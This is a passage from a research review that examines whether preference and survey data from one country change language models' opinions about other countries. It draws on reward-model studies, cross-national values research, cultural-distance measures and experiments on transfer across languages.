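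This result deserves little weight. Its only public account appears to be a post that an online forum rejected as machine-assisted, although the post mentions public code that others could check. The model was tiny, the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, and 600 pairs may have been too few to change its opinions. The reported own-country advantages are also hard to interpret, because they compare each model's score for its own country with its scores for the other three. Every model matched the two English-speaking countries better, so this measure would favour the American and British models even if all four were identical.

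Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, used PRISM for a more careful study, of reward models instead of chat models. They trained one for each of seven countries: Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. Their method starts from an existing "global" reward model and uses its scores in two ways. Filtering removes most of the pairs on which the global model already agrees with the country's raters, since these teach nothing distinctive. Weighting then reduces the influence of pairs on which the two strongly disagree. The weight is

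min( e^((r₊ − r₋)/β), 1 )

where r₊ and r₋ are the global model's scores for the replies that the rater preferred and rejected. If the global model scores the rejected reply higher by 2 and β is 1, the pair counts for only 0.14 of a normal one.

The table shows how often the reward models predicted raters' choices in conversations held back from training, averaged over the seven countries. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. "Disputed pairs" are pairs on which the global model disagreed with the country's raters.

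| Training | Small model, all pairs | Small model, disputed pairs | Tülu 3, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6% | 0% by definition | 62.6% |
| All of the country's ratings | 62.1% | 27.4% | 62.9% |
| Filtering only | 46.9% | 63.0% | 39.1% |
| Filtering and weighting, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% | 61.8% |

For the small model, using a country's own ratings added 3.5 points, and the new method added another 1.3. The much larger Tülu 3 model hardly improved, rising from 62.6 to 63.0 per cent with the best version, which used weighting alone.

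Even after training on all of a country's ratings, the small model agreed with the raters on only about a quarter of the disputed pairs. Filtering alone raised that to 63 per cent but made the model worse than chance overall, probably because training only on the global model's mistakes partly taught it to reverse that model's judgements. The full method gave the small model its best overall score but taught it little more about the disputed pairs than ordinary training did. Oh and colleagues intend this, because they regard strong disagreement as a possible sign of careless rating or extreme views, but it could equally show where a culture differs most.

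The researchers also tested the small reward models on GlobalOpinionQA by having them score each answer option. The match with opinion rose from 83.0 to 92.6 for Chile, from 84.0 to 92.5 for Mexico and from 82.9 to 91.9 for Canada, and fell slightly for Australia. But the test covered only these four countries, which the researchers chose partly because the method had already worked best there. The three increases are also suspiciously similar, so training may simply have made the predicted shares more even, which would improve the match in most countries. Testing the model trained on Chilean feedback against Canadian opinion would help show whether this happened.

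Even if the reward models did learn national opinion, a chat model trained with them might not. Starling's reward model showed clear opinions about countries that did not appear in its chat model.

### What the raters have to choose between

Several of these weak results may have occurred because raters can only choose between the replies they are shown, which are often very similar. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' values through post-training and found that supervised fine-tuning largely set them. Preference tuning on widely used datasets changed them little or not at all, because the preferred and rejected replies expressed nearly the same values. When the researchers built artificial pairs whose values differed widely, preference tuning did change the models' stances.

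Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) measured how narrow the choice of replies is in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a Meta paper presented at the ICLR conference. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw everyday chatbot requests, such as for travel advice or writing help, and chose among four replies. Three were written to differ in values, mostly along the traditional–secular and survival–self-expression scales of the Inglehart–Welzel map. The fourth was Llama 3.3 70B's default reply.

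The average preference was near the middle of both scales, but every country had many people in each corner of the map. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models and had GPT-4o judge the values in their replies. In English, almost all the models' scores fell in the secular, self-expressive corner, compared with only 41 per cent of the human scores. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models became more traditional in Hindi.

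Developers usually get candidate replies for feedback by sampling a model several times. In 60 to 80 per cent of cases, a set of four replies contained none expressing traditional values, or none expressing survival-oriented values. Making the sampling more random didn't reliably help, since it varied the wording more than the values.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all the candidates are secular, a religious rater can only choose the kindest or clearest, and a secular rater may well choose the same one. The value each rater places on faith cancels out in the Bradley–Terry model because the replies are all equally secular. A company could replace its American raters with Indian or Nigerian ones and end up with much the same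 training data.

A model's lean towards Western opinion may therefore come less from the people who rated its replies than from the model that wrote them. The four-country experiment may have had the same problem, because it used PRISM's replies. Zhang and colleagues found that these replies also varied little in values, even though they came from 21 models.

The proposed remedy is to ask one model to write four replies together that "represent diverse values". Averaged across models, this raised the share of sets with at least one traditional reply from 15 to 60 per cent, and the share with at least one survival-oriented reply from 30 to 53 per cent.

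The researchers then tested whether models could learn more from varied replies. Using PRISM's prompts, they compared three kinds of candidates: ordinary samples from one model, PRISM's original replies from 21 models, and varied replies from one model. For each of the four values, a judge based on GPT-4o picked the candidate that best expressed it, and two Llama models were fine-tuned on those choices. The same judge then compared each model's replies from before and after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models won barely more often than chance when trained on either of the first two kinds of candidates, but about 70 to 90 per cent of the time when trained on the varied replies.

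That training experiment replaced human raters with a judge that always favoured one named value, so its choices were far more consistent than those of any real population. The experiment shows that a difference in values can fail to show up even with such a consistent rater when the candidates are ordinary, but it didn't test how much of the difference between, say, Brazilian and Indian raters would come through if the candidates varied.

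Community Alignment, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues later collected, makes it possible to test this. It has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from the same five countries. The candidate replies were written to differ, and two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people rated the replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure how much people disagree about the same replies.

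The first results are mixed. Agarwal and colleagues compared training on Community Alignment with training on their own survey-based data for India and Brazil. Training on Community Alignment moved the model moderately closer to India's profile of cultural values but not to Brazil's. When Indians compared replies from the two trained models, they had an estimated 62 per cent chance of picking the survey-based model's as more typical of their country. Brazilians had no clear preference. Agarwal and colleagues argue that ratings of ordinary chatbot replies reflect many things people like in an answer besides cultural values.

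The training method itself may reduce national differences. When Agarwal and colleagues trained country models on their survey-based data, the models kept 30 per cent of the variation between the countries' profiles with supervised fine-tuning and 18 per cent with DPO. Both methods lost most of the variation, although the data clearly distinguished the countries.

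## How far opinions are shared across countries

Transfer may have more to do with people than with models. If Americans and Kenyans hold similar opinions, a model trained only on American answers will get many Kenyan ones right, just as a table of American survey results would. Opinions could overlap in three ways:

- Nations may have similar priorities, in which case a model can reuse American answers as they are.
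- Age, religion, income and education may relate to opinion in the same way everywhere, so that a model could work out a country's views from the kinds of people who live there.
- Opinions may come in the same packages everywhere, so that a country's views on one issue indicate its views on another.

### Similar priorities

Much of the evidence on shared priorities concerns values, the broad goals that guide people's lives. In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) compared how people in 63 nations rated values such as honesty, equality and wealth on a scale from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). They grouped the values into ten types and used data from adults in 13 nations, about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations and about 19,000 students in 54. In all three groups, people on average rated benevolence (caring for people close to them)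 highest and power lowest. Self-direction and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) came just below benevolence.

Most nations' value priorities were close to the cross-national average. Schwartz and Bardi correlated each nation's ratings of ten types of values with the average of the other nations, and the mean correlation was 0.92 for adult samples, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students. The lowest correlation among the 13 adult samples was Chile's, at 0.80. The two North American nations averaged 0.95 for teachers and 0.93 for students. A model trained only on American priorities would therefore rank the ten types in roughly the right order for most of the world.

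Africa was the exception, with mean correlations with the world average of 0.80 for teachers and 0.73 for students. The black African samples rated conformity highest and gave unusually little weight to self-direction. Unreliable data in a few samples, including ones from Nigeria and Uganda, probably explains part of the poor fit. But African nations correlated with one another at 0.92 and 0.94, which would be unlikely if their answers were mostly noise. Ghanaian data would therefore predict Nigerian priorities much better than the world average does. American data could predict them even less well than the average, because two nations that correlate with the average at 0.93 and 0.73 could correlate with each other at only about 0.43.

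Groups whose ratings correlate this highly can still disagree a lot. Teachers' and students' average ratings correlated at 0.93, yet the two groups differed significantly on eight of the ten value types. The correlations are high mostly because people nearly everywhere care more about kindness than about power, which doesn't help predict which of two countries cares more about power. Schwartz and Bardi also first shifted every sample to the same overall mean, to remove national differences in how people use the rating scale. A model that predicts survey answers has to get those differences right too.

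### Variation within and between countries

Studies have also found that people differ more within countries than between them. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, tested this in three datasets: 41,968 students and teachers from 67 countries, 42,359 people from 19 European countries, and 84,887 World Values Survey respondents from 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries, and concluded that this refutes strong claims that culture determines values. Only conformity seemed to be both shared within a culture and distinctive to it. Falk, Becker and colleagues (2016), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, studied patience, altruism, trust and willingness to take risks among 80,000 people in 76 countries. These preferences differed substantially between countries, but even more within them.

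Even when most variation in opinion lies within countries, two countries can have very different opinion distributions, so one country's data may not predict another's. Suppose that 60 per cent of people say yes to a question in half of all countries and 40 per cent say yes in the other half. Only 4 per cent of the total variation in answers then lies between countries, because people within each country are so divided. But using a country from one half to predict a country from the other would give an error of 20 percentage points and the wrong majority. Even for the imaginary countries A and B, which hold opposite views, only 20 per cent of the variation lies between countries.

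*Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"* (2025) gives the between-country share by subject, using 243 questions that the latest World Values Survey asked in 59 countries. The table's right-hand column expresses each share as a yes/no question like the one above, with half the countries leaning each way.

| Subject | Variation between countries | Equivalent yes/no split |
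|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 9% | 65% yes against 35% yes |
| Economy | 13% | 68% against 32% |
| Corruption; migration | 17% each | 71% against 29% |
| Religion | 26% | 75% against 25% |
| Sexuality | 31% | 78% against 22% |

The study describes the variation for science and technology as low, but it is still equivalent to a 30-point gap between the two groups of countries. For sexuality, the gap is 56 points. Countries hardly differ on some questions, such as how important family is, and American answers should predict other countries' answers well on those. Differences between countries accounted for no more than half of the variation on any question.

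Greenfield (2013), a psychologist replying to Fischer and Schwartz, argues that they would not have found the same result decades earlier, because variation within countries has probably grown relative to variation between them. Greenfield's theory is that poor, rural and isolated communities hold more collectivist values, while wealth, schooling and contact with outsiders make people more individualist. A country that is developing unevenly will contain both. If that is right, a person's circumstances should predict their values fairly well wherever they live.

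### Similar effects of age, religion, income and education

*DVMap* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) trained models to predict a person's survey answers from a profile of 11 characteristics, including age, religion, income, education, language and country. The data were answers to 16 World Values Survey questions, on subjects such as family, happiness and trust in the police, from ten countries, including the United States, China, Egypt and Brazil. The models reasoned about how the profile bore on the question before picking an answer, and were rewarded in training when it matched the person's actual answer.

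The method keeps only profiles whose members all gave the same answer to a question, which Zhu and colleagues call high consensus. But only about a third of the respondents shared a profile with anyone else. The rest meet this standard automatically because each is the only person with their profile. The filter also discards the clearest evidence that people with identical profiles can disagree.

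Zhu and colleagues tested the models on eight countries left out of training: Nigeria, Iran, Pakistan, Indonesia, Vietnam, Australia, Mexico and Türkiye. Accuracy rose by 16.2 percentage points for the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters), 10.7 for the 1.7B, 2.8 for the 4B and 5.3 for the 8B. The researchers conclude that the models learned links between personal characteristics and values that hold across borders, and that national labels matter less than these links.

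The gains in new countries are real, but their cause is less certain. The prompt still names the country, so the model can use information about Nigeria or Iran from its earlier training. Even without the name, a profile that lists Russian as the person's language and Orthodox Christianity as their religion would narrow the possibilities considerably. The paper doesn't report a swapped-country control, which would have helped identify the cause, or compare the models with guessing the most common answer. The trained 8B model was right 48.6 per cent of the time on new profiles from the training countries. In Ziaei's study, which used other World Values Survey questions, guessing the most common answer was right 52.6 per cent of the time.

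A test on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters suggests that gains in predicting individual answers transferred to new countries better than gains in matching the distribution of opinion. The model's accuracy rose by 12.8 points on new profiles from the training countries and by 11.5 points in the countries left out of training. The Wasserstein distance between the distributions of its answers and people's answers fell by 0.044 in the training countries but by only 0.014 in the others.

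Another test switched only the income in a profile between high and low. After training, this switch changed the models' answers less often on subjects unrelated to money, such as religion and trust. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models base their answers on the whole profile instead of a single detail. It could equally mean that training made the models rely less on profiles and give common answers more often.

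### Why countries still differ

In the European Social Survey, by contrast, alignment with models seems to differ more by country than by any demographic characteristic. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* compared the default answers of ten models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. Each person received an alignment score for how close their answers were to a model's. Swedes had the highest average score across the models and Bulgarians the lowest, with a gap of 0.090. The largest demographic gap, 0.051, was between Protestants and both Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. The gap between men and women was only about 0.01.

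Comparing the widest gaps slightly favours country over demographics, because the extremes of 30 countries tend to lie further apart than those of two genders or a few religious groups. It is fairer to compare how much of the variation in individual scores each explains. Country alone explained between 7 and 28 per cent, depending on the model, which was at least roughly as much as all 15 demographic characteristics combined. Country and demographics together explained considerably more than either alone.

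To check whether countries scored differently only because different kinds of people live in them, the researchers also reweighted the samples so that every country had roughly the same mix of ages, incomes, religions and other traits. The differences between countries barely shrank. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.032 to 0.029.

These results can both be right, because a characteristic can have the same effect in two countries that start from very different levels. Suppose 90 per cent of non-religious people and 70 per cent of religious people in one country think same-sex couples make good parents. In a second country, the figures are 50 and 30 per cent. Religion lowers support by 20 points in both. A model trained on the first country's data would correctly predict that religious people in the second are less supportive, but its estimates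 for both groups would be 40 points too high. Reweighting the second country's data to include fewer religious people wouldn't remove the 40-point difference between the countries.

The European data fit this pattern fairly well. A statistical model that lets the effects of country and demographics depend on each other predicted alignment scores only moderately better than one that adds the effects up, which suggests that demographic differences work in much the same way across Europe. This evidence is indirect because the scores measure closeness to a language model's answers, not opinions themselves. Two populations could disagree with each other and still be equally far from the language model, so the 0.090 gap in scores between Swedes and Bulgarians is a minimum for how much their opinions differ.

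The effects may vary more outside Europe. Of the earlier studies that the paper reviews, one found that demographic effects on values differ significantly between countries, while another found that culture hardly changes the effects of age and gender. The effects of psychological traits can also vary. In *The link between intuitive thinking and social conservatism is stronger in WEIRD societies*, Yilmaz and Alper re-analysed data from 7,263 people in 30 societies. They found that relying on intuition goes with social conservatism more strongly in WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) societies. A model that learned the strength of that link from Americans would overstate it in non-WEIRD societies.

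The effect of country also depends on the questions asked. The European survey includes 21 items based on Schwartz's theory of values, each of which describes a person and asks respondents how similar they are to that person. For most of the language models, country explained much less of the variation in alignment on these items than on the full set, which also covers subjects such as gay rights, climate change and trust in institutions. This agrees with the research showing that abstract values are widely shared. But benchmarks such as GlobalOpinionQA consist largely of questions about current politics, so the similarity of values probably overstates how well American data can predict other countries' answers to them.

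### Whether opinions come in the same packages

A model can also use one opinion to predict another, as *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* shows within the United States. When a small Llama model was trained on one topic at a time, the largest gains were on trust after training on COVID or politics, and on subjects such as social media and online dating after training on technology companies and AI. These topics are related, either because the same people tend to hold both opinions or because the questions overlap.

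The smaller gains between unrelated topics probably come from the model learning how evenly to spread its probabilities, rather than which opinions go together. In another part of the study, fine-tuning lowered the model's average Wasserstein distance from American opinion on new questions from 0.22 to 0.13. Without fine-tuning, a single adjustment to how evenly the model spread its probabilities, the same for every question, lowered the distance to 0.17, more than half of the improvement.

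Training on one question may not improve a model's accuracy on a similar one. Zhu and colleagues' training questions covered trust in people the respondent knows, but training made a model 6 points less accurate on trust in people met for the first time. By contrast, the training questions also covered confidence in the police, and accuracy on confidence in the courts rose by 13 points.

If related opinions help a model within one country, it is reasonable to expect them to help across countries too, provided that the opinions are related in the same way there. Neither study tests this, and one of the best-known relationships in American politics often doesn't hold elsewhere. Americans who are conservative on cultural issues, such as abortion, also tend to oppose economic redistribution. In *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?*, Malka, Lelkes and Soto (2017) looked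 for this pairing in World Values Survey data from 99 nations and found that it was uncommon. It was more common for culturally right-wing people to be economically left-wing. Malka and colleagues interpret this as a contrast between people who want both cultural and economic protection and people who want freedom in both areas.

An invented example shows what can go wrong. A model has learned from American data that 70 per cent of cultural conservatives oppose redistribution, compared with 30 per cent of cultural liberals. It then has to predict opinion in a country where the relationship is reversed. The model has the correct figure for the share of people there who are culturally conservative, which is 80 per cent.

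| Group | Share of population | Predicted to oppose redistribution | Actually oppose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural conservatives | 80% | 70% | 35% |
| Cultural liberals | 20% | 30% | 65% |
| Whole country | 100% | 62% | 41% |

The model predicts that a clear majority opposes redistribution, when a clear majority supports it, an error of 21 points. A prediction of 50 per cent, made without any cultural information, would have been off by only 9 points, so using the American pairing made the prediction worse. More accurate information about the country's culture wouldn't have helped, because the model had already estimated the country's conservatism correctly.

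National results can hide this kind of mistake. If the country were evenly split between conservatives and liberals, the model would correctly predict 50 per cent opposition nationally but be wrong by 35 points about each group. Detecting such errors requires individual responses, which the World Values Survey has and GlobalOpinionQA lacks.

### Cultural distance

If transfer comes from shared opinions, it should be weaker for countries whose opinions differ more from those of the source country. In 2020 a team led by Michael Muthukrishna proposed a way to measure such differences, using World Values Survey answers and a statistic that geneticists use to compare populations, the fixation index. In its simplest form, the index for one question is

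(H_T − H_S) / H_T

where H is the chance that two people picked at random give different answers. H_S is the average of that chance within each of the two countries, and H_T is the chance when the researcher pools them with equal weight. The index is 0 if the two countries have identical opinion distributions and 1 if everyone within each country agrees but the two countries give different answers. Averaging over many questions gives the cultural distance between the countries. Measured from the United States, Canada and Australia are close, and Egypt is among the most distant.

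A small distance between countries can represent a large disagreement. For example, countries A and B could hold opposite views, with two random people from the same country giving different answers 70 per cent of the time and two from the pooled population doing so 75 per cent of the time. The distance would then be (0.75 − 0.70)/0.75, or about 0.07.

A model trained on American answers should match Canadians better than Egyptians, by a margin that reflects each country's cultural distance from the United States. If training only taught the model to spread its probabilities more evenly, the benefit should depend little on distance. The match should worsen sharply with distance on questions about sexuality and religion, but only slightly on the importance of family.

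Scores after training are not enough to test this, because distance from the United States is correlated with other factors. Egypt is poorer than Canada, and Egyptians have written less English-language text than Canadians, so a model might predict Egyptian opinion badly even before fine-tuning. Gains from training can mislead in the opposite direction, because a country with a low starting score has more room to improve. Comparing the model with a copy trained on Egyptian answers, as in the missing experiment described earlier, would help separate these explanations, because both would start with the same knowledge of every country.

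## How a model could carry opinions across countries

Shared opinions are one reason for transfer, but a model may also learn something from one country's data that applies elsewhere. There are four explanations of this kind, and several could be true at once. They predict gains in different places, so experiments can help tell them apart.

### A shared answer pattern

Training may simply teach a model how people answer surveys, wherever they live. If so, survey data from any country would make an overconfident model's answers less extreme. The model's probabilities would then be better calibrated, meaning closer to the shares of people who choose each option.

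If this explanation is right, most of the gain should remain in the swapped-country control, because a general habit doesn't depend on which country the prompt names. Cao and colleagues found that about half to nine tenths of the gain remained when the prompt named a random country.

A model that still improves with a random country named may have learned a general habit, opinions that nearly all countries share, or both. Questions on topics missing from the training data are a better test, since the model can't have learned the usual answers to them in training. With a random country named, Llama 3 8B Instruct still improved by 0.16 to 0.18 on such questions in the left-out countries, so a general habit probably accounts for much of the gain. It can't account for all of it, because naming the right country helped the models more after training than before.

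### Knowledge that training draws out

A model's pretraining text includes news, travel writing and survey reports from many countries, so the model may have learned more about Egyptian opinion than its answers show. Training on other populations could then teach it to answer as members of whichever population the prompt names, including Egyptians. If so, its predictions should improve mainly when the prompt names a population, and the gains should shrink when the prompt names the wrong country.

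This explanation requires the model to already have knowledge of other countries. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, how people in each of 40 countries would answer ten World Values Survey items. Given only a country's name, the models generally placed countries close to their latest surveyed positions on the Inglehart–Welzel map, though their placements tended to be several years out of date. The models may partly have been recalling published versions of this well-known map. Eriksson and colleagues found much poorer estimates for everyday norms, so models' knowledge is probably uneven.

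*The Culture Within* looks for such knowledge inside three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.5 27B. The researchers used another language model to write 9,261 everyday situations from descriptions of customs in 75 countries. One is about what a host in Indonesia should do with a wrapped present. They gave each model the situation and the country's name, then recorded its hidden state at the last token before the answer, from a layer about halfway through the network. A hidden state is a long list of numbers that the network computes internally.

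For each country, they averaged the hidden states over all its situations and subtracted the average for all 75 countries. The result is a vector, v, that captures how the model's processing for that country differs from the rest. The distance between countries j and k is

1 − cos(v_j, v_k)

so the distance is 0 if the vectors have the same direction, and it increases with the angle between them.

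The researchers then calculated distances between countries from the World Values Survey, which covers 43 of the 75. Each country's profile combined its average answers to 33 questions, on subjects such as religion, trust and gender roles, with its two coordinates on the Inglehart–Welzel map. Across the 903 pairs of countries, the distances inside the model correlated with the survey distances at 0.34 for Llama, 0.28 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen.

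Neighbouring countries often have similar values, so a model that had learned only where countries are would also produce some correlation. To remove this effect, the researchers predicted both the model distances and the survey distances from three measures: how far apart each pair of countries lies, whether they belong to different world regions, and whether they belong to different subregions. They then correlated what the predictions left unexplained. The correlations fell only to 0.25, 0.23 and 0.44. When the researchers shuffled the country labels 2,000 times, the resulting correlations were almost never as high as those with the correct labels.

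The correlations are modest, but they may be understated because the researchers fixed the layers in advance. At the best layer, all three models reached correlations of 0.51 to 0.54 before the correction for geography.

However, each country's vector comes from its own set of situations, which reflect its customs, and these controls don't account for that. Situations about deferring to elders presumably come up more for some countries than for others, and people in those countries may also give similar survey answers. Some of the correlation could therefore come from the situations rather than from anything the model associates with the country's name. Computing the same distances with the names removed would show how much of it does.

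Another experiment in the paper shows that a model can have knowledge about a country and fail to use it. Llama correctly answered that declining a second helping is polite in Sweden. When the prompt stated that it was impolite there, Llama answered that it was impolite and described this as a Swedish custom. In situations where the models had answered correctly given only the country's name, Llama kept to the correct answer only 25.5 per cent of the time when the prompt included a false claim, and Gemma 17.6 per cent. When the researchers blocked the network's access to the claim but left it in the prompt, these figures rose to 88.9 and 85.7 per cent.

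The researchers taught the models to use this knowledge by fine-tuning them on situations from 67 countries, including examples in which the right reply corrects a false claim. The models then gave the correct answer despite a false claim 85 to 92 per cent of the time in those countries, and 86 to 93 per cent in the eight countries left out of training. They still followed true claims in more than 85 per cent of cases, so they hadn't just learned to contradict everything. This is the clearest evidence that training a skill on some countries can help a model use what it knows about others, although it concerns customs and not opinions.

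A simpler version of the training used only situations that named the country. The table shows the percentage of replies that matched the documented custom when the prompt gave only the country.

| Model | Countries in training | Countries left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6 → 70.4 (+11.8) | 60.2 → 67.0 (+6.8) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.9 → 73.9 (+10.0) | 62.5 → 70.5 (+8.0) |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 73.7 → 78.2 (+4.5) | 73.7 → 77.3 (+3.6) |

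The gains in the left-out countries were 58 to 80 per cent as large as those in the training countries. Drawing out existing knowledge would produce this pattern, but so might learning to recommend more formality everywhere. Before training, the models' default advice followed Western office etiquette: be punctual, speak directly, and treat everyone as equals. Most of the training countries are not English-speaking, and many have more formal or hierarchical customs. A general shift towards formality would therefore improve the advice for many left-out countries, even without any knowledge of them. A swapped-country control would help to rule out this explanation.

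The study also shows why this explanation predicts so little about default answers. Of the 75 countries, naming the United States changed the hidden state least in all three models, so a model given no country name behaves much as if the prompt had said "United States". If its default answers are about Americans, better knowledge of Egypt won't improve them. Across countries, the more a name changed the hidden state, the more it improved the advice, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65.

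The opinion experiments only partly fit this explanation. Giving the model the right country name helped more after Cao and colleagues' training, as the explanation predicts, but the global gains that Bhattacharyya and colleagues found after training on American ads probably came from default answers. Suh and colleagues' models learned to use the names of American groups, but no study has tested whether this carries over to the names of other countries.

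### Opinions that don't depend on language

A multilingual model could hold one set of opinions and express it in whatever language the user writes. Training on English data would then change its answers in every language. Or the model could have partly separate opinions in each language, in which case English training might leave its German answers unchanged.

In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2026) asked 15 models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian whether they agreed with 239 statements from European voting advice applications, which are online questionnaires that match voters with parties. Six models answered reasonably consistently when the researchers varied the wording. For those six, the overall left–right position of the answers in the other languages did not differ significantly from that in English. Answers in German,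 Spanish and Italian favoured environmental protection more than answers in English did, but such differences were rare and didn't match the differences that surveys find between populations.

Similar answers in five languages could come from one set of opinions, or from separate sets that happen to agree. To find out which, Weeber and colleagues used DPO on English data only to make two of the models, Phi 3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, more left-wing or more right-wing. They built 20,000 examples for each direction from English-language party manifestos. In the left-wing version, the preferred reply agreed with left-wing statements and disagreed with right-wing ones.

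The answers shifted by nearly the same amount in all five languages. After training, Phi's answers did not differ significantly between languages, and Llama's did so only on the welfare state, after right-wing training. The right-wing versions shifted further than the left-wing ones, probably because the original models already leaned left.

This is good evidence that political training carries over between Western languages, at least in small models, but it doesn't show why. English may function as a kind of first language that governs the others, or all the languages may be so closely connected that training in any of them would have the same effect. Weeber and colleagues can't tell which, because they trained only in English. They also caution that Chinese or Arabic might behave differently.

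Moving a model's answers by the same amount in every language can improve the match with some countries and worsen it with others. Suppose a model predicts 50 per cent support for a policy in every language, while actual support is 60 per cent in the United States, 70 per cent in Germany and 30 per cent in Egypt. Training on American answers moves the prediction to 60 per cent in English, German and Arabic. The error for Germany falls from 20 points to 10, but the error for Egypt rises from 20 to 30. If training had only this effect, predictions would improve for countries on the same side of the model's original prediction as the United States and worsen for the others.

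#### When the language of the prompt matters

The language of a prompt can affect the opinions a model expresses. Liu and colleagues put their World Values Survey questions to eight models in English and in the main language of each of ten countries. They chose countries where the survey had used a single language, including China, Japan, Russia, Vietnam and Brazil. They used three kinds of prompt: one that named no country, one that told the model to answer as a person from the country, and one that also gave five real results from there. Switching from English to the local language improved the match with the country's survey results in over 82 per cent of the 240 combinations of model, country and prompt type.

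The improvements were modest. The table shows average scores across the eight models.

| Prompt | China: English → Chinese | Germany: English → German |
|---|---|---|
| No country named | 0.812 → 0.837 | 0.841 → 0.861 |
| Country named | 0.836 → 0.859 | 0.861 → 0.877 |
| Country named, with five real results | 0.860 → 0.877 | 0.858 → 0.890 |

For both countries, translating the prompt helped about as much as naming the country in English, and doing both worked better than either alone. World Values Survey results in *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) also suggest that a matching language helps a model take on the matching national persona. Liu and colleagues also found that translation worked better for languages that are spoken mainly in one country. A prompt in Spanish may produce an average of opinion across the Spanish-speaking world instead of, say, Uruguayan opinion.

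These results seem to conflict with those of Weeber and colleagues. The choice of languages can't fully explain the difference, because both studies included German, but the studies also asked the models different questions. Weeber and colleagues asked whether the model agreed with a statement, whereas Liu and colleagues asked for percentages based on the model's understanding of how humans may respond, even when they named no country. In that case, a question in German suggests that the humans are German. A model could hold one set of information about opinion and use the language, like a country's name, to select the part that applies.

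The two studies also measured different effects. Weeber and colleagues' main result concerns how training changes answers. If German answers start two points to the left of English ones and training moves both ten points to the right, the shift is uniform but the two-point gap remains. Weeber and colleagues' significance tests could easily have missed a gap that small, and a gain of 0.02 for Germany is also small.

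Newer work suggests that the prompt's language can strongly affect what a model writes. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 political and social topics in 16 languages. On each topic, the models argued for a position, argued against it, and wrote neutrally. For each combination of model, language and topic, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the two sides apart, then used it to measure which side the neutral passages were closer to. The prompt's language accounted for 62 per cent of the systematic differences in where the neutral passages fell between the two sides, and the choice of model for 12 per cent.

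That is strong evidence that language makes a difference, but it doesn't show that models adopt the views of the people who speak each language. No language leaned the same way on every topic, and the pattern matched cultural values no better than chance. The systematic differences made up only 12 per cent of the variation between passages, and the wording of the prompts accounted for most of the rest. Every model received the same translated phrases, so an awkward translation could have shifted all of them together. Amayuelas and colleagues also measured neutrality against each model's own arguments in the same language, so a change in those arguments can move the neutral point.

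Even if a model answers differently in Korean and English, a company that tunes it on American data can still shift its answers in both languages in the same way.

### Closeness of culture or language

People in similar countries tend to hold similar opinions, which alone would make transfer between those countries easier. The model could add to this effect if it processes questions about, say, Jordan and Lebanon in much the same way, because training that changes its answers about one should then also change its answers about the other. The country vectors in *The Culture Within* suggest that models group countries to some extent. If so, gains should be largest in the countries or languages closest to those in the training data.

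Two studies have tested this, though neither measures opinion distributions. *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs* covers customs in 13 Arab countries. Each question offers three completions of a statement about local life, only one of them correct. The researchers gave four models 12 examples from one country, then tested them on all 13 countries. They either put the examples in the prompt or used DITTO, a form of preference tuning that treats the human-written examples as better than the model's own attempts.

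The similarity between two countries poorly predicted how much accuracy improved. The researchers measured similarity by comparing the dataset's statements about each country, then correlated it with the improvement. The average correlations ranged from −0.27 to 0.33, depending on the model, the method and the type of test. On multiple-choice questions, they were positive for the two general multilingual models and negative for the two models built for Arabic. Geographical distance gave equally inconsistent results. However, the similarity scores varied little between countries, so this analysis could easily have missed a real effect.

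Examples from outside the region are more revealing, because the cultural gap is much larger. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 51.7 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly before training. After training with DITTO, it scored 69.2 per cent on average with examples from an Arab country, 69.9 per cent with American examples, and 67.2 per cent with examples from either of two Indonesian regions. The American examples worked about as well as the Arab ones, which suggests that culture is not what transferred.

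Two results strengthen the earlier suspicion that the examples mostly taught the models to handle multiple choice, which is closer to a shared answer pattern than to cultural transfer. First, DITTO raised Gemma 2's multiple-choice score by an average of 22.8 points from 34.6 per cent, barely above the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing, whereas SILMA, an Arabic model that began at 70.8 per cent, gained only 1.1. Second, when the researchers measured which completion had the highest probability under each model instead of asking it to pick an option, DITTO changed each model's average score by no more than 1.3 points in either direction.

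In *MET*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied moral decisions in English, Spanish, Chinese, Korean, Hindi and Malay. Each problem describes a dilemma and a character with certain values, and the model must predict whether that character would find an action acceptable. The researchers adapted the dilemmas to each culture, for example by replacing Amazon with a Korean technology company. They then trained Qwen3-4B in one language at a time and tested it in all six.

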